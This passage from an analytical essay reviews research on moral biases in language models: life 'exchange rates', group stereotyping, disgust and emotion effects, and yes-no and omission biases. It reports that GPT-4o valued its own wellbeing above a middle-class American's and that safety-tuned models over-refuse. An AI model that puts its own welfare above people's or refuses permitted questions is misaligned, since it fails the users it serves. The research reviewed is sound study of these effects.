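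The size of the ratios depends heavily on scope neglect. Because the slope a is in the denominator, a model that barely responds to numbers will show very large exchange rates. The model in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* that scored saving sixty people only slightly above saving two has a slope of about 0.19. With that slope, a utility gap of 0.43 between one Japanese and one American life is enough to produce a rate of ten to one. If the difference between the two utilities has a standard deviation of 1, the same gap means that the model picks the Japanese person about two times in three. Doubling the slope would cut the rate to about three to one without changing the preference between two single lives. A rate of ten to one may therefore combine a moderate preference for one group with a very weak response to numbers.

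In October 2025 Pirate Wires published a rerun of the experiment on newer models, adding race, sex and immigration status as categories. GPT-5 valued the non-white groups almost equally but valued a white life at about a twentieth of the others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 valued a white life at an eighth of a Black one, and Grok 4 Fast, from xAI, valued the races roughly equally. DeepSeek-V3.1, a Chinese model, ranked the races much as GPT-5 did, but it was unusual in valuing native-born Americans above immigrants, including more than four times as highly as skilled immigrants.

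A developer's home country doesn't seem to predict any of this. The racial results are consistent with protection, but developers may not have intended it. Mazeika and colleagues found that models' preferences become more alike as the models get larger, and they suspect that overlapping training text is the reason. Training text could produce these preferences even if most of it is about Americans. A sentence about saving a Nigerian from a deadly illness may be warmer, and more likely to come from a charity appeal, than one about saving an American.

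### What a forced choice measures

Critics object that a model forced to choose will appear to have a preference it doesn't have. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) tested this by having GPT-4o compare lives from different countries on two rating scales. On a four-point scale without a midpoint, its answers ranked the countries. When the researchers added a neutral midpoint, GPT-4o consistently rated the lives as equal.

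Many other models take a neutral option when offered one. *Mind the Gap* (2026) asked 24 models for their stated preferences and let them answer that they had no preference or that it depends. The share of neutral answers ranged from 48% to 100% across models.

However, indifference alone would not produce a ranking. *Utility Engineering* asks every question in both orders, so a model that answers "A" whenever it has no preference will choose each option 50% of the time. A ranking that still appears must reflect some preference, however slight. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) supports this view with tests of social bias. Adding the option "prefer not to answer" rarely moved models' preferences by more than five percentage points, and their remaining answers showed much the same biases as before. But declining to answer is different from saying that two lives count equally, so this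 result is weaker evidence about GPT-4o than the test with the neutral midpoint.

The wording of the original question is also a problem, because it asks which "implied state of the world" the model would prefer without making clear that the people in the other option die. When one critic reran the experiment with this stated explicitly, GPT-4o's rate fell from about six American lives per Japanese life to fewer than two. Mazeika's team has also said that the rates move much closer to one when a model reasons before answering. Both changes bring the model's answers closer to treating the lives as equal, as it does when given that option.

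GPT-4o probably has a mild preference between groups that breaks ties. That would matter if it had to give a single hospital bed to one of two equally sick patients. The preference is much weaker than a willingness to let ten Americans die to save one Japanese person, and nobody has shown that any model would do that in a realistic decision.

Mazeika and colleagues also tried to replace a model's preferences with those of a simulated citizens' assembly. They used language models to simulate Americans with profiles drawn from census data, then trained a small LLaMA model to match the group's choices. The model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73% to 91% on test questions, and its political bias fell. But an assembly of simulated Americans, like a pool of raters from one country, would keep any bias its members share.

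### The model's own side

The exchange-rate method also gives the most literal test of whether a model favours its own kind. Mazeika and colleagues used it to compare the value models placed on years of healthy life for different individuals. GPT-4o valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AI systems above that of certain people.

The wording may explain part of this too. In the critic's rerun, the smaller GPT-4o-mini valued a healthy year for "you" much more than one for "an AI assistant based on the GPT-4 architecture". A model that favored its own kind should value the two about equally. The model may be treating "you" as a word for a person, as the human writers in its training text would.

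Most models in the Moral Machine study favored humans over pets, often more strongly than people do. GPT-3.5 became an exception, as its score fell from 0.7 in earlier versions to 0.2 in later ones. If the preference for humans is group loyalty, it is loyalty to the human writers and raters, since the model itself is not human. The preference may not be a failure at all, because many people would say on reflection that a human life is worth more than a pet's. The dilemmas also don't test how much weight a model gives to an animal's suffering when no human life is at stake.

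### Expecting some groups to behave worse

A model can be biased in its opinion of a group without giving less weight to the group's welfare. *Detecting Subtle Biases* (Bali, Farsi and colleagues, 2026) studied such opinions in twelve models, using 1,016 short descriptions of ethical, unethical and neutral acts. For each act, the model rated how likely members of different groups were to do it, from "very low" to "very high". The researchers converted the ratings to numbers from 1 to 5 and then to shares that add up to one across the groups. A group's score is its average share of the ethical acts minus its average share of the unethical ones. For instance, if a model always rated citizens "high" and immigrants "low" for ethical acts, and did the opposite for unethical ones, immigrants would score −0.33.

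Four of the twelve models, including GPT-5 and GPT-4o, scored immigrants at zero. All four LLaMA models scored them negatively, from −0.22 to −0.51, and GPT-4o-mini gave −0.28. A citizen partial to their own country's people would also score immigrants negatively. The models aren't citizens of any country, so their negative scores most likely come from what citizens have written about immigrants, though the study can't confirm this.

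Every model also gave negative scores to people with little formal education and to overweight people. GPT-4o gave overweight people −0.17, although in the Moral Machine dilemmas it slightly favored saving unfit people over fit ones. A model can therefore rate a group's conduct poorly and still favor saving its members, so testing only one of these would give a misleading picture of how the model treats that group.

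Two results do not fit a simple preference for the mainstream or the powerful. All twelve models scored capitalists lower than socialists, with scores for capitalists between −0.19 and −0.41. All twelve also scored people sceptical of AI below zero, and eleven scored people who have adopted AI above zero. The second result looks like a bias towards the models' own side, but it could equally come from enthusiastic writing about technology, which tends to portray sceptics as obstacles.

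### Misjudging what other people value

The evidence that models describe Western societies more accurately than others is stronger than the evidence that they favor those societies. In *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues (2026) asked several GPT models to estimate how the average person in each of 48 countries would answer a survey of six moral values: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. They compared the estimates with the answers of about 90,000 people. The models tended to overestimate how much people in the United States, Canada and Australia care about moral matters, and they underestimated this for people in Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia.

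Dolan (2026) reports in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* that the errors were largest for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. To check whether using English caused the errors, the researchers surveyed 4,666 more people in nine countries, in local languages, and prompted the models in the same languages. The underestimates remained, and they also appeared with a different theory of morality and data from 63 countries. The survey participants answered online and may have been more educated or better connected than their compatriots, so some of the gap could come from the human data.

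Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) found a similar pattern when they had a multilingual model make the moral evaluations itself. Its answers varied with the language of the question but best matched national surveys from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries.

A model can make these mistakes about what people believe without lacking concern for them. GPT models underestimated the moral concern of Nigerians, yet GPT-4o valued Nigerian lives far above American ones in the forced choices. Parochial empathy would lower both the estimates and the value placed on Nigerian lives. Sparse or slanted training text about Nigeria would explain the poor estimates without implying that the models value some lives more than others.

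Mohammad Atari, one of the researchers, attributes the errors partly to the training text and partly to the way developers turn models into acceptable chatbots. Dolan adds that developers often rely on Western reviewers in this second stage. The study tested only finished models, so it can't separate the two influences.

Such mistakes can still lead to unequal treatment. Hume's judge has to sympathise with the people an action affects, which requires some idea of what matters to them. In an example from Dolan, a mental health chatbot trained on Western norms might put a user's personal boundaries before loyalty to family, against the values of many East Asian users. Weighing everybody's interests equally would not prevent this, because the chatbot would be wrong about what those interests were.

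## Tests of finished models: disgust and irrelevant emotion

Critics charge that disgust distorts moral judgment in two ways. People may condemn a harmless act only because it disgusts them, or an unrelated source of disgust, such as a foul smell, may make them judge other things more harshly. The evidence for the first effect is disputed, and large replications have found little evidence for the second. Although language models can't smell, they learned from human writing, so their own writing might show either effect.

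### Harmless acts that people find disgusting

*Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?* tested GPT-4o, o1-preview and GPT-5 on taboo acts that harm nobody but that people strongly condemn. The title recalls a 1993 study by Haidt, Silvia Koller and Maria Dias, who asked people in Brazil and the United States about a family that ate its pet dog after a car killed it. In that study, how much an act bothered people predicted their verdicts better than how harmful they thought it was.

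In the models too, ratings of how bothersome an act was predicted ratings of how wrong it was, and ratings of harm did not. A model could produce this pattern without feeling anything. Writers who call an act revolting usually also call it wrong, so a model that learned from them would give similar ratings on both questions.

The choice of stories may also explain why harm ratings predicted so little. If every act in a test is harmless, the ratings probably vary too little to predict much. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) used a wider range of stories, including cruelty, cheating, and a man who cooks and eats his dead dog. The acts that the models rated as more harmful were also the ones they condemned more.

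The three GPT models were slightly more lenient than people and less inclined to want someone to stop the act. This is some evidence against the argument that approval training exaggerates whatever most raters feel, because exaggerating raters' disgust should have made the models harsher than people. But other parts of training may have pushed the models towards tolerance, so the result doesn't rule out this effect.

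In a second study, the researchers tested GPT-5 as an agent by asking it to help carry out such acts. GPT-5 consistently condemned them but often helped anyway, though it always refused when the request made a malicious intention explicit. The researchers see its help with acts it condemned as a failure to turn moral judgments into constraints on action. But someone can find it wrong to eat a dead pet and still think the decision belongs to the owner. On that view, GPT-5 is right to refuse because of malice but not disgust, and its condemnation of the harmless acts matters much less than it seems to on a questionnaire.

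"Crocodile Tears", another study, found a similar gap between what models report and what they choose. According to the Ash Center at Harvard, the study tested Claude, GPT, LLaMA and DeepSeek models on hard ethical tradeoffs. The models reported feeling conflicted but then made sweeping, decisive choices.

### The weight models give to purity

Haidt and his colleagues sort moral intuitions into types called foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, purity (or sanctity) and, in later versions, liberty. Purity is the foundation closest to disgust. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) traces it to the psychology of disgust and contamination and links it to the idea that immoral acts can desecrate the body. If models had learned a strong tendency to condemn what disgusts people, they should judge violations of purity harshly.

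In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) asked 21 models to rate 116 short scenes from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong). In one of the purity scenes, a man has sex with a frozen chicken before cooking it. Kirgis compared the ratings with those of a nationally representative sample of Americans. On average, the models judged violations of purity, loyalty and authority less severely than the Americans did, and violations of care, fairness and liberty more severely. They differed most from the Americans on loyalty.

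*MM-MoralBench* (2024) reports a similar result for models that interpret images as well as text. People rated purity violations as the most wrong, but most models were worst at recognising them. The models often classed these scenes as acceptable or morally irrelevant. They also tended to misclassify them as violations of care or fairness, which resembles how the students in Royzman's interviews expected Julie and Mark's relationship to hurt somebody.

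*MM-MoralBench* treats the low sensitivity to purity as a misalignment with human values. A critic who blames sentimentalism for condemning harmless acts should see it as an improvement. By Hume's standard, whether it is a flaw depends on the case. Desecrating a grave, for example, may distress the family, and a model that missed this would be wrong about whom the act affects.

*AI Psychometrics* reported that earlier models seemed to put more weight on purity than politically moderate Americans do. The type of test may explain part of the disagreement with Kirgis, who asked about particular scenes. The usual moral foundations questionnaire also has questions about which considerations matter to morality in general. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by Nunes and colleagues that found gaps between the abstract principles models endorse and their judgments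 of concrete cases. A model could therefore rate purity as important and still find little wrong in the frozen chicken scene.

It is also disputed whether models get closer to human values as they become more capable. Kirgis found that almost every company's larger and more capable models were further from the human average, mainly because they gave less weight to values such as loyalty and authority. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* cites earlier research in which larger models matched human values more closely.

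Kirgis found that models from the same company resembled one another, which would make sense if each company's tuning shaped its models' values. But companies also choose their own training text, and Kirgis doesn't claim to know which stage of training produced the differences between companies.

### Emotions inside the story

Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, tested whether mentioning an emotion changes a model's verdict on an act. They selected 4,678 situations that people had submitted to a Reddit forum for judgment and on which opinion was divided. GPT-5.1 rewrote each situation twice, adding a positive emotion to one version and a negative emotion to the other. For example, a narrator who buys a purebred puppy instead of adopting from a shelter does so "feeling joy" in one version and "feeling remorse" in the other.

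Seven models rated each original situation and both new versions from 1 (a clear moral violation) to 7 (entirely acceptable or praiseworthy). Four people did the same for 100 of the situations. The table shows how far the average ratings of the new versions moved from those of the originals.

| Rater | Positive emotion | Negative emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +1.21 | −1.15 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | +0.92 | −0.52 |
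| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.79 | +0.12 |
| Qwen3-30B | +0.64 | +0.15 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | +0.47 | −0.45 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 | −0.24 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| Four people | +0.20 | +0.25 |

Saim and Jiang conclude that positive emotions make models more approving and negative emotions make them less so, and that people don't show this pattern. Only four of the seven models fit the pattern. Negative emotions slightly raised the ratings of two others, and positive emotions slightly lowered those of Gemini 3 Flash. The claim about people is based on four participants whose responses differed, with negative emotions lowering one person's average rating by 0.26 and raising another's by 0.85.

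These four people also rated all three versions of each situation, so they could notice that only the emotion had changed, whereas the models rated each version separately. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, each of 132 people saw only one version of a dilemma, and vivid descriptions of suffering made them 10.5 percentage points more likely to choose to break a moral rule. Most of the 22 models in that study shifted by 5 to 15 points when the researchers changed the context in this or other ways. Emotional wording can therefore affect people's moral judgments too, although a victim's suffering is more obviously relevant to a moral choice than a narrator's mood.

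Many of the emotions Saim and Jiang added reveal something about the person who performs the act, although the two describe these emotions as not directly tied to it. Wheatley and Haidt used hypnosis to make the *judges* feel disgust, whereas Saim and Jiang attribute the emotion to the person being judged, and one of their sentence patterns, "Out of [emotion]", presents it as the motive. A father who cuts his teenage daughter off from the internet out of fear for her is acting differently from one who does it out of anger, even if the restrictions are the same.

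Hume's judge would treat such motives as evidence of character. When someone disowns his foster parents, Smith's spectator might find his joy repellent and his remorse fitting. Neither philosopher would tell a judge to ignore these feelings.

The results for particular emotions mostly make sense on this view. Compassion raised the models' ratings more than any other positive emotion. Remorse also raised them. A person who regrets a wrong recognises it, and people often forgive more readily for that reason, though Saim and Jiang call the result paradoxical because remorse is unpleasant. Relief lowered the ratings, possibly because it suggests that the narrator expected to be caught.

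A model that weighs emotions this way could have a small average shift because some negative emotions excuse an act while others make it look worse. GPT-5.1's shifts had a standard deviation of about 0.8 points around its small averages, so many individual ratings did change, though some of this may be ordinary variation between answers. Qwen3-8B seems to respond more crudely, as if a pleasant word made any act better. In 79% of situations, its ratings went up with the positive emotion and down with the negative one.

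Errors are easier to identify in Saim and Jiang's second test, which uses groups of four claims with nearly the same wording, two reasonable and two not. In one group, a woman expects her boyfriend to take her to dinner, either because it is their anniversary or because she cheated on him. The researchers added the same pair of emotions to all four claims. Feeling proud may change how each claim sounds, but it shouldn't make expecting dinner for cheating more reasonable than expecting it for an anniversary.

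With a negative emotion, LLaMA 3.1 8B rated the unreasonable claims above the reasonable ones in 20% of the groups, and Qwen3-8B did so in 19%. For GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, the figure was 3% or 4% with either kind of emotion. The researchers also found that the gap between the two kinds of claim narrowed in 18% to 58% of groups, but random changes would narrow it about half the time, so these figures are weak evidence about the effect of emotion.

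### A foul smell before the question

*Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment closer to those on incidental disgust. Its 60 distractors are half short texts and half images, with equal numbers of pleasant, neutral and unpleasant ones. In one unpleasant text, you are waiting for a friend at a train station when a drunk man who smells of urine grabs your sleeve. In a neutral one, you brush out an elaborate hairdo after a party. The moral question follows, introduced by the word "Later".

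The first test used 687 choices with a clearly right answer, such as whether to help or ignore the victim of a hit-and-run. LLaMA 3.2 3B gave the right answer a probability of 96% with no irrelevant text before the question, 75% after a neutral text, 74% after a pleasant one and 66% after an unpleasant one. About 21 of the 30 points lost after an unpleasant text therefore came from adding any irrelevant text, rather than from its unpleasantness. For GPT-4.1 and two other small models, unpleasant texts lowered the probability by less than three points.

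On dilemmas with no clear answer, the texts changed the probability of each choice by 10 to 21 percentage points on average, and neutral texts had nearly as large an effect as unpleasant ones. For GPT-4.1, the average change was 10.2 points after neutral texts and 11.4 after unpleasant ones. Unpleasant images had effects similar to those of the texts, but generally weaker.

Emotion had a much stronger effect in the second test. The models judged 500 everyday situations as good, acceptable or wrong. The table gives the average probability of the verdict "wrong".

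| Model | No distractor | Pleasant text | Neutral text | Unpleasant text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 55% | 47% | 61% | 87% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 51% | 34% | 47% | over 99% |
| Qwen3-4B | 56% | 35% | 43% | 81% |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 44% | 48% | 52% | 75% |

Unpleasant texts raised the figure by 24 to 53 points more than neutral ones did, so irrelevant text alone can't explain these results. All ten unpleasant texts had the effect, so it doesn't depend on one strange story.

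By comparison, the bitter drink in the large replication did not make people judge more harshly. On this test, GPT-4.1 shows the failure that critics attributed to human sentiment much more clearly than people do.

The prompt may explain why. In this test, the distractor was in the system prompt, the standing instructions that tell a model what role to play. It addressed the model as "you" and said that "you" are later asked to evaluate a situation. A model could treat this as an instruction to play someone who has just had a horrible encounter, and respond as if in a harsh mood, as most readers would probably expect of such a person.

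Some of the models' written reasoning fits this explanation. After a text about a messy roommate, Qwen3-4B considered that the user might be "in a bad mood" and that this could influence the decision. Shaw and colleagues likewise suggest that models answer by estimating what someone in that situation is likely to do. If so, the models learned a common belief about how moods affect judgment, which would explain their verdicts without any feeling of disgust. A user who mentions a foul-smelling train could still receive an unfairly harsh verdict on a colleague.

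The effect became less predictable with longer descriptions. Shaw and colleagues gave the models 250 detailed accounts of personal conflicts from the same Reddit forum. After unpleasant texts, the probability that GPT-4.1 cleared the writer of blame fell from 90% to 81%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. For Qwen3-4B, it rose from 44% to 62%. Gemma 3 4B was more likely to clear the writer after pleasant and neutral texts, but not after unpleasant ones, and LLaMA 3.2 3B's judgments hardly changed.

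People who ask an assistant about a quarrel usually give details, as these writers did. The rise from 55% to 87% may therefore overstate the effect in ordinary conversations, though the Reddit results don't show that irrelevant text is harmless.

Shaw and colleagues also tried two remedies on the clear-cut choices. Telling the models to ignore morally irrelevant context didn't consistently help, and for Gemma 3 4B and LLaMA 3.2 3B it made the effect larger. Letting Qwen3-4B reason before answering made little difference.

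The three small models showed some of this sensitivity before instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, so tuning didn't create it. Before tuning, unpleasant texts lowered the probability of the right answer by 5 to 9 points. Tuning reduced that drop to 2 or 3 points for Gemma and Qwen but increased it to 30 for LLaMA.

### Steering a model towards disgust

Tak and colleagues induced disgust more directly, either by telling the model in a prompt that it was feeling disgust or by adding a pattern of numbers associated with disgust to the model's internal activity while it worked on an answer. They tested open-weight models, including Qwen3 4B and LLaMA 3.1 8B and 70B.

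The researchers gave the models short stories about harm, unfairness and impurity, some of them from Wheatley and Haidt's experiments. For each story, the models rated five statements on a five-point agreement scale. The researchers averaged the ratings for wrongness and punishment into a condemnation score, and those for harm and bad consequences into a harm score.

Both methods raised condemnation overall, but stories with higher harm scores still received more of it, especially from models that reasoned before answering. Disgust thus seems to have made the models harsher, while their judgments still varied with harm. If they condemned acts more severely than their own harm ratings would have led them to without disgust, the increase is the kind of error critics have in mind.

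Critics expect disgust to matter most for impure but harmless acts, such as eating a dead dog. Tak and colleagues included stories about such acts but don't report the results for them separately. The increase could therefore come from a general harshness that affects judgments of cheating just as much.

The two methods also support different conclusions. Models told in a prompt that they felt an emotion tended to reason about how a person with that emotion would behave, and often went to extremes. One refused every gamble even when the prompt described its fear as mild. Such a model is acting a part as instructed. Changing a model's internal activity had smaller and less reliable effects that looked more like human ones. This suggests that the models have internal representations that connect disgust with condemnation, but it doesn't show that an ordinary conversation would activate them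 strongly enough to change a verdict.

Tak and colleagues count a model as human-like when disgust makes its verdicts harsher, though they note that this effect is disputed in people. Judged against the later, larger studies of people, a model whose verdicts did not change would be more human-like.

Reasoning made models more consistent in their choices between gambles and other options, but it also made them more responsive to induced emotions. In some models, induced anger increased blame and punishment only when they reasoned first. The models often used reasoning to work out what the feeling implied, rather than to correct it as a rationalist might hope.

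### Emotion or wording?

Much of what looks like emotional bias may be a general sensitivity to how a question is worded. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, gives an example with no emotional content. Earlier researchers had found that GPT-4o seldom recommended diverting a runaway trolley so that it would kill one person instead of several, which suggested that the model followed a rule against killing. Himmelreich found that the phrase "Should I" had triggered safety refusals. When he asked whether diverting the trolley was morally permissible, GPT-4o approved 99% of the time.

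*Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* reports that even changing the labels on two options can alter a model's answer. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* reviews two experiments by Kilov and colleagues, in which models generally outperformed non-experts on standard moral stories. According to the review, this success disappeared when the researchers wrote new stories that mixed the morally important facts with irrelevant ones.

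A test of emotional bias therefore needs a neutral text of similar length for comparison. Shaw and colleagues included one, and its effect accounts for most of LLaMA 3.2 3B's decline on the clear-cut choices but not for the harsher verdicts on everyday situations. Saim and Jiang compared each emotional version only with the original, not with a version containing a neutral phrase such as "on Tuesday", so their results don't show how much of each change was due to the emotion.

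Greater capability seems to make models less sensitive to emotion and context, but not reliably. When Saim and Jiang added emotions, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash changed their average ratings much less than the small models did. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic were less sensitive to context than older ones, but newer LLaMA and DeepSeek models were more sensitive. Models that usually followed moral rules shifted about as much as models that didn't.

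Being larger did not make the Gemma models less susceptible either. After unpleasant texts, the probability of the right answer on Shaw and colleagues' clear-cut choices fell by 11 points for Gemma 3 27B and by 2 points for the 4B version. GPT-4.1, the most capable model they tested, was nearly unaffected on those choices but judged other people's everyday conduct much more harshly. In Saim and Jiang's tests, its successor GPT-5.1 hardly responded to a narrator's emotions, but they did not test whether describing a foul smell before the question would change its verdict.

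## Comparing models before and after preference training

A test of a finished model can't show where a bias came from, because the model's answers reflect every stage of its training. Testing the base model as well helps narrow down the source. If the base model already has the bias, tuning didn't create it but may have strengthened it. If only the chat-tuned model has the bias, something after pretraining either created it or made an existing tendency visible.

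That "something" includes example answers, examples of refusing dangerous requests, and preferences, which developers often add in several rounds. The test also changes. A chat-tuned model gets the question as a user's message, sometimes under a system prompt. For a base model, the researcher has to present the question so that an answer is the likely continuation, which doesn't always work. In Raiyan's study, the smaller LLaMA 3 base model often failed to answer in the required format.

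A base model that shows no bias is especially hard to interpret, because a model that picks its answers at random will also treat the named child and the famine alike, on average, and so look impartial.

### Inaction and "no"

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) provides the most direct evidence that tuning creates moral biases. The paper examines omission bias, the tendency to judge harm done by acting as worse than equal harm allowed by not acting. In the first study, a representative sample of 285 Americans and four chat-tuned models (GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1) received 22 dilemmas. According to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025), thirteen were moral dilemmas, such as whether to blow the whistle on unethical practices, and nine set self-interest against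 the common good, such as whether to save water during a drought.

In the moral dilemmas, the models endorsed inaction more often than people did. This was true whether or not acting would break a moral rule, so respect for rules can't fully explain it.

In the other nine, the models were more altruistic than people. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that people chose to help about half the time, whether or not helping required them to act. The models also helped about half the time when helping meant acting, but 99.25% of the time when it meant leaving things as they were. Much of their apparent altruism may therefore be omission bias.

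A model with only a bias toward answering "no" could also appear to have omission bias if the questions are about whether to act. In their second study, with 474 people, Cheung and colleagues reworded the dilemmas to distinguish the two biases. 404 Media gives an example in which you are on an important call and your roommate has a serious problem. The two questions are whether you leave the call to help and whether you stay on the call rather than help. Answering "no" to both is a contradiction.

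Suppose a model answers "yes" to the first question 20% of the time and to the second 40% of the time. "Yes" means helping in the first question and staying on the call in the second, so the model chooses to help in 20% of its answers to the first and 60% of its answers to the second. The 40-point gap between these rates is its yes-no bias. Their average, 40%, shows a mild preference for staying on the call. Averaging largely cancels out a bias toward either word, because such a bias raises one rate and lowers the other.

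The omission bias appeared again in the second study, and most of the models also tended to answer "no", while people did not. A third study, with 491 people, found the same two biases in everyday conflicts adapted from Reddit posts. In that study, people's answers differed by 4.6 percentage points between the two wordings, according to 404 Media, while the four models' answers differed by 9.8 to 33.7 points.

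The fourth study compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find the source of the biases. The chat-tuned version showed both biases strongly. The base model did not, and neither did Centaur, a version that other researchers had tuned on about ten million responses from people in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur's result shows that further training doesn't by itself produce the biases. Because Centaur had also learned to answer experimenters' questions, its result is less likely than the base model's to reflect a failure to understand the task.

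Centaur learned from people's choices, whereas a chat-tuned model learns partly from what people approve of in an assistant. Maier told Dolan that aligning the model with what "the company and its users considered good behavior" had induced the biases. But the experiment doesn't separate the effect of approval from the effect of example answers, which the chat-tuned model also learned from. The published abstract claims only that the biases "likely arise from fine-tuning models for chatbot applications".

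### Biases that people do not have

If the fourth study is right, tuning can give a model a bias that it did not copy from people, since the raters had no marked preference for "no". But they may have rewarded caution, and "no" is the cautious reply to many requests for permission. A model could then carry the habit of saying "no" over to questions where "no" means doing something drastic. Himmelreich's finding that the words "Should I" triggered safety refusals in GPT-4o fits this explanation. Approval would then be at least part of the cause, but as a side effect of rewarding caution rather than through partial sympathy.

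Preference training could also, in principle, amplify a small human tendency. A gap of 4.6 points means people gave the favoured word about 52.3% of the time. If raters favoured "no" that much when choosing between answers, a model that started out equally likely to say "yes" or "no" would, after training to the optimum with λ = 0.1, say "no" about 72% of the time, a gap of 43 points. But Cheung and colleagues don't count the human gap as a bias, and raters compare whole answers, in which a single "yes" or "no" may matter little.

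Omission bias fits the amplification argument better because people do have it, but that makes its absence from the other models puzzling. A base model trained on human writing should show roughly as much of it as people do, and there is even more reason to expect this of Centaur, which was tuned on people's choices in experiments. Centaur did not, which suggests that the fourth study could detect the chat-tuned model's large bias but perhaps not one of human size. If so, tuning may have enlarged the omission bias without creating it.

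One of the two biases is also more clearly a fault than the other. Many moral philosophers think that doing harm is worse than allowing it, and a judge could hold this view from any position, as Hume requires. But nobody can defend advice that reverses when a question is reworded without changing its meaning.

### Word, position and verdict

When a model answers "no", it rejects a proposal, writes a particular word and often picks the second of two printed options. Reversing the question doesn't show which of these influenced the answer. Huang (2026) separated these three influences in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, using 1.35 million answers from ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models to twenty dilemmas, some from Cheung's materials.

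Each dilemma offers one course that serves the greater good and one that follows a moral rule. Let p₊ be the probability that a model picks the greater good when "yes" stands for it, and p₋ the probability when "no" does. Then

stance = p₊ + p₋ − 1

bias = p₊ − p₋

Stance and bias both run from −1 to 1. In the roommate example, if help is counted as the greater good, p₊ is 0.2 and p₋ is 0.6, so the stance is −0.2 and the bias is −0.4.

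Huang then repeated the questions with "no" printed before "yes". Reversing the order leaves a bias toward a word unchanged but flips the sign of a bias toward a position, so half the sum of the two measured biases gives the word bias and half the difference gives the position bias. Replacing "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, and varying what each label means, isolates a third influence, which Huang calls verdict attachment. A model with a positive score tends to affirm whatever the question proposes, saying that it approves when asked if it approves and that it opposes when asked if it opposes.

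The table shows three models' results with reasoning switched off. Negative figures in the first three columns indicate a bias towards "no" or towards the option printed last.

| Model | Yes-no bias | Due to word | Due to position | Verdict attachment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |

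The two Claude models had the largest biases, although they gave fewer usable answers than planned. Their answers favored a particular word and a particular position on the page, with no measurable preference for rejecting proposals. GPT-5.6 Luna would pass the usual test of reversing the question, yet it had a strong tendency to affirm, and Claude Sonnet 5 had a somewhat weaker one. Reasoning brought Sonnet 4.5's yes-no bias 0.70 closer to zero. It left Luna's yes-no bias almost unchanged but reduced Luna's verdict attachment from 0.42 to 0.22.

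Wording mattered most in dilemmas where a model did not strongly favor either option. When Huang let the models state their decisions in their own words and used other models to classify the answers, 97.5% of the answers clearly favored one option. These decisions agreed well with separate ratings of how acceptable each course of action was (median correlation 0.87). The models' moral positions were therefore fairly stable, but the yes/no format obscured this.

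Part of Cheung's account of the yes-no bias still holds. Models do contradict themselves when a question is reversed, but they don't all tend to say "no", since some of the newest tend to say "yes". Where a tendency to say "no" exists, it can depend more on typography than on moral views.

The evidence for an omission bias is more reliable. Huang did not test for this bias, since the dilemmas were sorted by whether an option served the greater good, not by whether it required action. But averaging over both wordings of a question largely cancels a model's tendency to favor a particular word, position or verdict. A model that answered "no" to every question would appear to choose action half the time, so on balanced questions a strong tendency to answer "no" would hide an omission bias rather than create one.

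Huang tested no base models, so Cheung's claim about the source remains open. Huang shows that a score near zero can have several causes. GPT-5.4-mini was consistent even on dilemmas where it was nearly undecided, while the effects of word and position on Gemini 3 Flash were opposite and cancelled out. A base model's score near zero could reflect consistency, cancellation or random answers.

Option labels can distort a comparison even more. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg tested the chat-tuned LLaMA 2 7B on 50,000 driverless-car dilemmas from the Moral Machine. When the options were labelled "Case 1" and "Case 2", the model chose each about half the time and seemed to prefer swerving to continuing ahead, the opposite of an omission bias. When they were labelled "(A)" and "(B)", it almost always chose (B) or gave no valid answer, and its apparent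 preferences on nine attributes almost entirely reversed.

Oh and Demberg also found that an earlier set of these dilemmas had distributed the attributes unevenly between the labels, so a model that preferred the label "Case 1" could appear to prefer, say, young people. When they balanced the set, they found that some models were choosing at random on several attributes. LLaMA 2 is old and small, but the problem applies to any comparison across training stages. If tuning changes which label a model favours, its moral preferences may seem to have changed.

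### What base models have already learned

Base models contain a good deal of moral structure that their answers may not show. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* compared the internal activity of seven base models with that of their chat-tuned versions. For each of Haidt's moral foundations, such as care or purity, the researchers averaged a model's activity over scenes of that type and subtracted its average over other scenes, which gave a direction in the model's internal space. They checked whether Reddit posts that people had labelled with the same foundation lay further along that direction than posts about ordinary social conventions.

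All seven base models showed the separation for all five moral foundations. Chat tuning increased it for care in Llama 3.1 8B and for purity in Mistral 7B, reduced it for every foundation in Qwen2.5 7B, and hardly changed it in Llama 3.1 70B. The direction of the change differed across model families, which suggests that chat tuning has no single characteristic effect on moral concepts.

The study measured how well models distinguish kinds of wrong, not how severely they judge them. A model can classify a scene as concerning purity without judging it wrong. The result therefore shows that the concepts a disgust-based verdict would use come from human text, but it doesn't show whether the verdict does too.

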